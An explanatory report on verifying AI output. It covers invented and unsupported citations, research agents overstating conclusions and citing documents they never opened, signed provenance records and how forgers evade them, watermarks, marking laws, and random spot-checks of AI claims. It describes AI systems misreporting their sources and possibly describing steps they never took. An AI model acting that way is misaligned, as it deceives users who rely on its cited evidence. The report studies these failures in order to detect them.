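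An argument can be right even if a citation supporting it is fake. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite citing invented cases because they are right on the merits.

Fake citations get through more easily where one of these conditions is missing. People who represent themselves often have no access to commercial databases, which can charge up to $100 per query, and the free ones have gaps. Liu and colleagues had AI models check 132 genuine citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database, did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash misclassified 66% of them as fake, and GPT-5 misclassified 25%. In Canada, where a free public database covers every jurisdiction, a court could reasonably describe the check as a simple search.

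Opposing counsel may also fail to check citations for errors. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) reports a case in which both sides had used AI to argue. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, quoted in UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify*, the court urged lawyers to flag such errors more diligently because they might otherwise go undetected and affect the outcome.

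Looking up a paper is as easy as looking up a court case, but scientific publishing has no opposing counsel, and hardly anyone gains by checking references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) describes an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, with a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

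Software can do some of the checking for users, at least for web links. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that AI systems, mostly from 2025, gave in their answers. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. By this measure, the ten systems they compared on one set of questions invented 3% to 13% of their links. These figures are estimates, because the archive does not hold every page that ever existed.

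Rao and colleagues then turned the same test into a small program and let three models use it to correct their own answers. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, their breakdown of the final answers still classes 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% led to live or merely blocked pages. How well the program works also depends on the model using it. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

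### Whether the source supports the sentence

Courts are now seeing filings that cite real cases for things those cases do not say. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, which the Delaware Court of Chancery decided in November 2026, a lawyer learned that quotations in his brief did not appear in the decisions he cited. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the lawyer's correction removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. Finding the errors required reading the cases, not just confirming that they existed.

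In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in AI research reports. They had 14 models search the web and write cited answers to research questions drawn from a set of 130. A program paired each sentence with the link it cited, tested whether the link worked, and fetched the page. An AI judge then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the facts in it. The table shows six of the models.

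| | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

GPT-5.4's perfect score for working links is rounded, since one link in 2,159 failed. Its pages were relevant 93.7% of the time but supported the claim only 47.7% of the time. A user who opens a link and finds a page on the right topic therefore still knows very little about whether the page supports the claim. At most about 51% of the relevant pages did (47.7 divided by 93.7). For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives about 80%.

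Citations became less accurate as models searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two models could make. With two calls, the pages GPT-5.4 cited supported 78.6% of its claims. That figure fell to 45.9% with ten calls and 16.7% with 150. Claude Opus 4.6's figure fell less, from 80.0% to 57.9%. The links themselves stayed almost as reliable and relevant as before. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models get worse at tracking which fact came from which page as they gather more material. An answer based on two calls probably contains few claims, so the starting percentages may rest on small numbers. Longer research may also produce more supported claims in total, even if the share falls. Still, a larger number of citations is not a sign that an answer was prepared with more care.

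Several features of the test may make the models look worse than they are. The AI judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it or didn't mention it, or if the judge was uncertain. A failed claim may therefore be true, and another page that the model read may support it. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the model may not have meant it to cover. The judge saw only the first 5,000 characters of a page when it assessed relevance. If the same limit applied when it checked facts, it would have missed any support further down.

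The judge may also have been too lenient. Onweller and colleagues calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but AI models have a known weakness at this task. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations by replacing either the whole case or only the page number. Fourteen model set-ups caught 93–100% of the wrong cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in citations from court opinions and 52–83% in those from legal briefs. They missed wrong pages because they accepted a passage on the right topic as support for the claim.

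In the court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 99.2% of the citations that named the wrong case but only 36.5% of those that named the wrong page, and it wrongly flagged 4.1% of the valid citations. Its approval therefore multiplies the odds that a citation names the right case by about 120, but the odds that it names the right page by only about 1.5. Other models caught more of the wrong pages but usually raised more false alarms too. GPT-4o, for example, caught 60.6% of the wrong pages but also flagged more than a third of the valid citations.

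Liu and colleagues planted several kinds of errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search legal databases to find them. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often leave out the official page numbering. Page numbers are also a strict test, because the case may still support the claim on another page. Only 40.8% of the passages GPT-5 flagged contained a planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, working in Anthropic's Claude Code, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the errors. A law clerk could use either to decide what to read first, but neither is reliable enough to approve a brief alone.

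Lawyers still need to read the source when they use AI tools built for legal work. *Commit or Abstain?* cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. The paper also mentions an October 2026 court review of filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

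Even a page that supports the sentence may be weak evidence for it. For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through software that detects AI-written text. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if the page repeats an error that the assistant's own model tends to make, its agreement with the assistant proves little. Signed records of origin might eventually help readers spot AI-written pages, but only where publishers attach them.

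### Whether the conclusion follows from all the sources

A report can cite real pages and describe each one accurately but still reach a conclusion that they don't justify. Suppose three studies find that a treatment works in young adults and two find that it does little for older people. A report could conclude that "the treatment works" and cite only the first three, and readers would notice the problem only if they also read the other two.

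Mistakes become more common when an AI system combines documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three open-source research systems in which some AI agents search and summarise while others write the report. In one system, the agent that summarised single documents made mistakes in 0.9% of sampled sentences, compared with 61.6% for the agent that wrote the report's chapters. Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations rather than false statements. The agents ran on different models, so combining documents may not explain the whole gap.

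Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, studied overstated conclusions directly. They call the problem "smoothing", meaning that a report draws a stronger or broader conclusion than its sources warrant, usually by leaving out exceptions and conflicting results. Their method, SmoothScore, has five steps:

1. An AI model extracts the report's main conclusions, keeping any qualifications attached to them.
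2. Two AI agents go through every document that the report cites. One collects evidence for the conclusion, and the other looks for evidence that contradicts or limits it.
3. A model identifies the separate issues that the evidence bears on, such as cost or accuracy, and merges duplicates.
4. It sorts each piece of evidence under the issue it concerns, whichever side it favours.
5. An AI judge compares the conclusion with the sorted evidence and gives it a score from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). A score of 3 or more means that the conclusion is materially overstated, and 4 or more that it is severely so.

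One of their examples comes from a report on how to build AI models that handle both text and images. Some models generate an image as a sequence of units called tokens, much as a language model generates words. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, start with random noise and gradually refine it into an image. The report concluded that the token approach "appears more promising" than one centred on Stable Diffusion. Step 1 extracts that sentence.

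In step 2, the supporting agent finds that people preferred images from Emu3, a token model, to those from SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. The sceptical agent finds a table in the same Emu3 paper showing that Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on GenEval, an automated test. Another cited paper contains results suggesting that the conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Step 3 produces issues such as how well the two approaches perform and how well each fits the way language models are trained. Step 4 groups the human ratings and the GenEval scores under performance, where they plainly conflict. The judge in step 5 therefore has to decide whether "appears more promising" fairly describes mixed results. Singha Roy and colleagues use the claim to illustrate smoothing, because some of the evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole supports a narrower claim.

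Checking each citation separately would probably have missed this, since the Emu3 paper does contain a result that favours the token approach.

Singha Roy and colleagues applied SmoothScore to seven systems on four sets of research questions. These are the results for the largest set, which has 65 questions.

| | Mean score | Materially overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) | Documents per report |
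|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 19 |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 22 |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | 17 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | 39 |

The other three sets gave similar results. Even the best system materially overstated about a quarter of its main conclusions. Gemini Deep Research used the most documents and did worst, although within each system, reports that used more documents were not noticeably more overstated. A long list of sources may make a report look better researched while also giving the system more material to oversimplify.

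The exact percentages are less certain than which systems ranked highest and lowest. Two people scored 73 of the claims without knowing which system had written them. They gave the same score 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time. The AI judge agreed with one of them about as often. But that person agreed on only 62% of the claims the judge rated materially overstated, so the true rates could be a good deal lower. The judge was GPT-5, made by the same company as the two best systems, and might share some of their blind spots. This could affect a close comparison but is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 27% and 93%.

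SmoothScore also cannot detect evidence that the report never cited. If an AI system found five studies and cited only the three that agreed, the sceptical agent would have nothing to object to. A user who relies on a good score still has to trust that the system chose its sources fairly.

One cause of smoothing is that the systems often cite documents they haven't opened. On the 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest they relied on search results, which in Luna's case were extracts with a median length of 585 characters. An extract that short may give a study's main finding but omit the conditions under which it holds.

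Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence. The share of materially overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Making only one of these changes helped much less. In one report on how AI systems can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, the original version said that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic", not permanent. It scored 4 because the sources also showed that permanently freezing parts of a model can work. The new version listed freezing among several options and scored 1, but it was less decisive, and someone who had asked for a recommendation might have liked it less.

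### How readers respond to citations

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found, in a randomised experiment with a sample representative of the US population, that links and citations made people trust AI search answers more even when the links were wrong or invented. This trust is unwarranted because it would not fall if the citations became less reliable.

Readers could correct for this by opening the links, but they rarely seem to. Chapekis and Lieb (2025), of the Pew Research Center, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that when Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link in it in only 1% of visits. Someone who commissions a long research report may be more careful than someone glancing at search results. But opening a link shows only whether it works and roughly what the page is about, and AI systems already do well on both.

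AI companies have more incentive to add links to an answer than to check that each link supports its sentence. Adding links is cheap and makes the answer more convincing, while checking them costs money and is invisible to most users. A lawyer who pads a brief with bad citations faces an opponent who may expose them, but an AI company's users mostly read its answers with no one to do the same.

### Which checks software can do

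Software can already do most of the checking that sources exist. AI companies could run a test like Rao's on every answer before the user sees it, and courts could screen filings as they arrive. The user would then have to trust the archive or database behind the test. A person would still have to look at the unclear cases, because treating every citation without a matching record as fake would penalise people who cite obscure but genuine decisions.

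Software can only partly check whether a source supports a claim. A program can confirm that a quotation appears in a document word for word, and an AI model can flag passages that don't seem to match their sources. Verma's results suggest that a person should still read the cited passage when a decision depends on it, because judging support is where models most often mistake a passage on the right topic for one that makes the right claim. This takes minutes rather than hours if the citation gives a page number, so AI products could help by linking to the exact passage instead of the top of a long document.

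New court rules focus on these two checks. One rule, quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*, requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Texas has proposed requiring signers to vouch for the citations, quotations and holdings in their filings, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). A lawyer can reasonably promise all of this after reading the cases. The judge decides whether the cases make a winning argument, after hearing from an opponent who has good reason to point out what the brief left out.

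The reader of a research report has no such opponent, though SmoothScore's sceptical agent is a partial substitute. Similar software could print the strongest contrary passages beside each main conclusion, and a string search could confirm that the quotations were genuine. Singha Roy and colleagues found that such evidence helped AI models improve their reports at least as much as the full documents did, at a tenth to a fifth of the length. They did not test whether it helps human readers. Even with the evidence sorted, someone has to weigh a lower GenEval score against people's preferences, and the answer depends on what the images are for. The two people who scored the 73 claims gave different scores 42% of the time, even though they had the same instructions.

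## Signed origin records for images and documents

A reader who opens a cited page can see whether it supports the answer, but often can't see who or what produced the page and its pictures. Judging by eye doesn't help much. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people did little better than chance at telling AI-generated faces from real portraits. Software that looks for signs of AI also makes mistakes. With provenance, the device or program that makes a file also records where it came from, and anyone can check the record later.

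Content Credentials is the best-known standard for signed origin records. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other organisations began developing it in 2021, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) oversees it. The coalition's members include the camera makers Sony and Nikon, the Associated Press, Google and OpenAI.

### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. The camera first records facts about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. The specification calls these statements assertions.

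The camera then computes a hash of the image, a short fingerprint that anyone with the file can compute again. A common method, SHA-256, turns any input into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Changing one pixel of the photograph changes its hash just as much, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

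Next, the camera puts the hashes of the image and the assertions into a single statement, called a claim, and signs it with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Only someone with this key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. A certificate in the record identifies the key's owner. The assertions, claim and signature together make up a manifest, which the camera stores in the image file.

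At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture in Photoshop. The camera's hash no longer matches the image, so Photoshop adds a second manifest that lists the edits, refers to the camera's manifest and contains a hash of the new version. Photoshop signs the second manifest with its own key, and the newspaper publishes the file with both manifests.

A reader can now open the photograph in a validator, a program that recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers. If everything matches, the reader sees that a camera took the picture and that someone later cropped and brightened it. The reader can't recheck the camera's hash without the original image, so they have to trust that Photoshop checked it before the edit.

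If a forger then paints a boat into the published picture, the hash stops matching and the validator reports the change. But the forger can avoid this by taking a screenshot, which has no manifest. ImgKey, a website that explains the standard, describes a partial remedy called a soft binding, which is a looser fingerprint or a watermark that survives moderate changes such as resizing. A validator can use it to find a stored copy of the lost manifest.

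### What a valid record proves

When the system works, a valid record proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the picture shows what the caption claims. A photo captioned as a current street flood may be from last year, or it may be a photo of an AI-generated image on a screen.

Even the guarantee that nobody has changed the file has gaps. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the security of the standard and of products that use it, and found that the specification lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash so that people can later remove private details such as their location. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS coordinates out of the hash, so when the researchers changed the location in one of its photographs, a validator displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace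 a file's timestamp without detection. A picture from an Arizona government pilot passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file was the same.

Golaszewski and colleagues concluded that nobody should yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence. The faults are mostly in the engineering, and they propose repairs, though better engineering would not solve the problem of a camera pointed at a screen. Version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, included some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, from April, addressed none of their concerns.

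### Why a missing record proves little

How much a missing record should worry a reader depends on how often genuine and fake pictures lack one:

$$\text{odds of a fake after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{fake})}{P(\text{no record} \mid \text{genuine})}$$

If 5% of genuine pictures and 5% of fakes reach readers with a record, a missing record doesn't change the odds that a picture is fake. If 90% of genuine pictures had one and the share for fakes stayed at 5%, a missing record would multiply those odds by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. AI image generators also attach records, so a missing record can even make a picture less likely to be AI-generated. This would happen if 60% of AI images kept their records and only 5% of real photographs did.

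Few signed origin records currently reach the reader. Screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The Decoder found that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its record when a user saved it with the download button but lost it when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as".

Social media platforms could preserve the records but have often failed to. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms, all of which removed the record. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, but viewers had to click to see the description containing the label, "Altered or synthetic content", which didn't mention AI. Membership in the coalition has not been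 a good guide to whether a platform preserves the records. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the largest platforms, sat on its steering committee at the time, and TikTok has since joined them, according to The News International's *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling* (2026).

The publication Indicator tested whether platforms label AI-generated content. It published 516 AI-generated posts on five platforms, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169 of them, about a third. In another test, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. The result depended partly on the tool that made the image and the device used to upload it.

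### Whether labels help people judge

In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults read the same article, and half of them saw a label saying that AI had generated it. The label made people think the article was less accurate, though it gave them no way to find a mistake in it, and its other effects were limited.

Much of the research on AI labels measures how a label affects people's reactions, and can't show whether it helps them tell AI content from human work. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), experimenters often take material that people made and vary only the label. Jakesch and others did this with Airbnb profiles. Readers trusted profiles less when they were labelled as AI-written, but only if they believed they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written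 profiles.

Patchy labelling can also mislead. The same paper describes an "implied truth effect": when only some items have a warning, people find the others more credible, even after researchers explain the labelling policy. Some extra trust is reasonable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are AI-generated and no genuine picture gets a label. At LinkedIn's rate, 33 of the 933 unlabelled pictures would be AI-generated, or 3.5% instead of 10%. At Instagram's rate, the share would fall only to 8.7%, so a missing label would be almost no reason for extra trust.

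### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so removing the file's metadata doesn't remove it. In an image, it consists of pixel changes too small to see. It usually holds less information than a signed record, and readers need a detector to find it. OpenAI put both Content Credentials and invisible watermarks in Sora videos, but when the Post ran its test, only OpenAI staff could use the watermark detector.

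Watermarks matter most for text, because people copy and paste it without the original file. According to The Free Press Journal, Anthropic's watermark uses a secret key to influence how Claude continues a sentence when several options are equally natural. A detector could then count the options the key favours. In a simple version, the key might favour half of the available words and the model might pick a favoured word 60% of the time. Over 200 choices, the model would pick about 120 favoured words, a count that ordinary writing would reach only about 3 times in 1,000. Short texts are hard to identify because over 20 choices the model would pick only about 12 favoured words, which ordinary writing would reach about a quarter of the time.

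Short texts also leave less room to vary the wording without harming quality. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) quotes a co-chair of the group that drafted the EU's marking code as saying that quality suffers only in very short texts. The drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

Even a reliable detector would show only that Claude was probably involved. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release could carry the watermark because someone used Claude to tidy or translate it. Most readers can't check for the watermark, since Anthropic has so far limited access to its detector.

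### What the law requires

The EU and California both now require AI companies to mark some of what their systems produce.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: companies must mark output from newly released AI systems. California: first duties for AI companies |
| 30 September 2026 | California: SB 1000 revises those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: the marking duty extends to systems released before August |
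| 1 January 2027 | California: large platforms must preserve and display records |
| 1 January 2028 | California: duties begin for makers of cameras and other recording devices |

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to put machine-readable marks on synthetic images, audio, video and text. A July amendment gave older systems until December to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Act also requires visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest. That text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but human review may catch few errors.

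California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Under the version of SB 1000 that CalMatters (2026) publishes, each file must contain a hidden disclosure that identifies the company and system, the date, and whether AI created or altered the content. The disclosure must be extremely difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible, so a record that disappears in a screenshot may not be enough. Companies must also offer a free tool for reading the disclosure. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

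Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 also ended an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. In *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, Ball (2026) objects to the EU's hidden marks because a friend who receives a marked picture in a group chat learns nothing from them. From January, a companion California law, AB 2713 (also on CalMatters), will require platforms with more than two million monthly users to show whether a record identifies content as AI-generated. It will also bar them from knowingly removing the record where they can feasibly keep it. All eight platforms in the Post's test removed the record.

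Better preservation of records can expose people who need anonymity. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software, then sends footage to reporters anonymously. The file's record could identify her. The California rules try to limit this risk by not requiring platforms to display personal information.

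### Logs for text and analysis

Content Credentials can also sign a PDF report, which helps if someone doubts the report is authentic. But a person relying on an AI system's analysis usually knows where it came from and wants to know whether it is right. A record of how the system reached its conclusion would be more useful.

Suppose a city council asks an AI system how much local rents have risen, and it answers 6.2%. A good log would contain the data file the system used, the code it ran, the software versions and the results of each step. Another analyst could then run the same code on the same file. If the result is 4.8%, the answer is wrong or the log is incomplete. If it is 6.2%, the analyst knows that the number follows from the data and can examine the choices behind it. For example, the code may have left out flats that were empty last year. Running it again would repeat that choice,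 so someone still has to decide whether it was sensible.

For research that involves reading, the log would list each page the system opened, with a saved copy and its hash in case the page changes. This would let readers see when a system hasn't opened the documents it cites. In the tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only 2% of the documents it cited. Hardwig's layperson needed reason to believe that the expert had carried out an inquiry, and a log can provide evidence that an AI system did. A second run may still reach a different conclusion from the same pages, because language models don't always give the same answer twice.

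The software that runs the searches and calculations should write the log, because a model asked to explain its work may describe steps it never took. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one, so deleting an entry breaks the chain. If the company publishes the final hash or deposits it with someone else, it can't quietly rewrite the whole log later. The user still has to trust the company to have recorded everything.

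### Trusting the signer

Provenance therefore moves much of the user's trust from the content to the signer. This can still be an improvement, because a signer may be easier to judge than a single picture or report. A newspaper that signs thousands of photographs builds a track record and has a reputation to lose. Sometimes people also mainly want to know who signed something. A citizen who sees a supposed official announcement, for example, mostly needs to know whether the government issued it. The UK government is trialling the standard on some of its own material, according to Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

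The signer is often a device or program rather than a person. A valid signature from a camera is reliable only if the manufacturer has kept its keys safe, and it doesn't show that the photographer is honest. Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* describes how a named person can add their own signature, which gives a separate reason for trust.

A signer deserves trust only if that trust falls when the signer becomes less reliable, and signed origin records have failed to meet this condition in practice. Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could sign an AI-generated image as if it were a photograph. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, which should have warned anyone who checked its signatures. But when Golaszewski and colleagues examined the image months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator reported it as invalid, and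 neither mentioned the revocation.

The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional because asking about a certificate online can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend that validators instead download a full list of revoked certificates, which would let them check without disclosing which file the user has opened.

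## Checking a few random details instead of the whole answer

A valid signature on an AI system's report shows who issued it, but the reader still has to decide whether the report is right and may not have time to check all of it. A method from theoretical computer science lets them ask about only a few details, chosen so that a false claim will probably fail on at least one.

### Questioning a prover without trusting it

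Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether the balls were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same, the friend can only guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing right ten times in a row. Ten correct answers therefore give the colour-blind person good evidence that the colours differ, even though they cannot see the difference.

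Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) sets out the theory, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier that doesn't trust it. Goldwasser and colleagues explained in the 1985 version that the verifier must actively ask questions and accept a very small chance of error. An honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

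In the classical theory, the verifier is a program that never makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, replaced it with a person who sometimes does. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The AI makes a claim, which stays fixed along with any records it refers to. A revised answer starts a new review.
2. The user picks a detail and asks the AI for the evidence on it.
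3. The user checks that evidence. A single failure ends the review, and the user rejects the claim.
4. Each pass adds to a running total of evidence. The user accepts once the total reaches a threshold set in advance.
5. If the user runs out of rounds first, they reject the claim.

How much evidence each pass adds depends on how good the checks are. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check when the user does the check correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that they do it correctly. Counting the user's slips, a false claim passes with probability at most

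$$\bar{q} = 1 - c(1 - q)$$

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by $1/\bar{q}$. If the user will accept false claims at a rate of δ, they stop checking and accept the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

Zhang and colleagues proved two theorems about this rule. The first limits false acceptance:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim is false}) \le \delta$$

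It holds whatever the AI says, even if the AI is dishonest and adapts its answers to the user's questions. The second concerns true claims. If *a* is the lowest chance that an honest AI gives an adequate answer to a request, and *K* is the number of checks needed to reach the threshold, then

$$P(\text{accept} \mid \text{claim is true}) \ge \prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m$$

If the user has enough rounds to reach the threshold, the probability of accepting a true claim is at least the probability that the AI and the user both perform their roles correctly in every round. More checks reduce the chance of accepting a false claim, but each one also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim.

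### One conflict in a schedule

Zhang and colleagues use the example of an AI system that draws up a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. Before questioning the AI, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker having two sessions at once. The organiser then draws requirements at random and compares the times with the original records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15, the schedule fails that requirement whatever the AI says.

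Suppose a schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one. If an organiser picks requirements to check at random, with repeats allowed, each check has a 95% chance of missing the broken one, so the chance of missing it in *n* checks is 0.95 to the power of *n*. This falls below 5% only at the 59th check. Avoiding repeats takes far fewer checks, but after 19 there is still a 5% chance that the broken requirement is the one left, so getting below 5% means checking all 20, which is certain to find the conflict.

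Random checks work much better when errors are common. If the schedule broke five of the 20 requirements, 11 draws would be enough. But the organiser doesn't know how many conflicts there are, and a guarantee has to hold even if there is only one.

Longer lists require more checks. For 100 requirements and an organiser who does each check correctly 90% of the time, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the review needs 332 passed checks. Following up on entries that look suspicious could well find conflicts faster, but the AI's answers can steer such questions away from the problem, so the theorem doesn't count them. If the organiser chooses what to check at random only a fifth of the time and follows the conversation otherwise, the number rises to 1,663.

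### One wrong number in a matrix product

A test that the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977 does far better. It checks the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. To find each number in the product, one multiplies a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, entry by entry, and adds up the results. Suppose an AI system multiplies A by B and gives the answer C:

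$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}$$

The last number should be 12. To test C without working out the whole product, the user picks a random column *t* of zeros and ones. They multiply B by *t*, multiply A by the result, and compare this with C times *t*. If C is right, the two always match. Here there are four possible columns:

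| Random column *t* | A times (B times *t*) | C times *t* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

The wrong answer passes half the time, and no wrong answer can pass more often, however large the matrices are. Suppose there is an error in the second column of C. Changing only the second entry of *t* from 0 to 1 adds that error to the comparison, so the two sides can match for at most one of those values. At least half of all possible columns therefore reveal the error.

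Each pass doubles the evidence, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32. The fifth pass crosses the threshold of 20, and the chance of a wrong product passing all five checks is at most 1 in 32, or about 3%. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while five Freivalds checks take 15 million.

The schedule and the product each contain a single error, but the wrong number in the product affects half of the possible tests, while the conflict in the schedule affects only one in 20. The AI also has to commit to C before the user picks *t*. If the user revealed a choice of (1, 0) first, the AI could put any numbers in the second column and still pass.

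### When the person checking slips

Suppose the user makes a slip in 1% of checks and the AI always answers adequately. For Freivalds' test, $\bar{q}$ rises from 0.5 to 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. The table gives the highest possible error rates under these assumptions.

| | False acceptance, no slips | False acceptance, 1% slips | False rejection, 1% slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Freivalds checks | 3.1% | 3.3% | 4.9% |
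| 59 random schedule checks | 4.8% | 5.0% | 44.7% |
| All 20 schedule requirements once | 0% | 1.0% | 18.2% |

Slips barely change false acceptance, because a wrong claim usually has to survive several other checks too. They matter much more for true claims, since one mistaken failure is enough to reject them. None of the three reviews would ever reject a true claim without slips, but with them the 59 random checks could reject almost half of all good schedules. The random review would also need a 60th check to bring false acceptance back under 5%. These are worst cases, in which every slip produces the wrong verdict. An organiser who rechecked each failure before rejecting a schedule would save many good ones.

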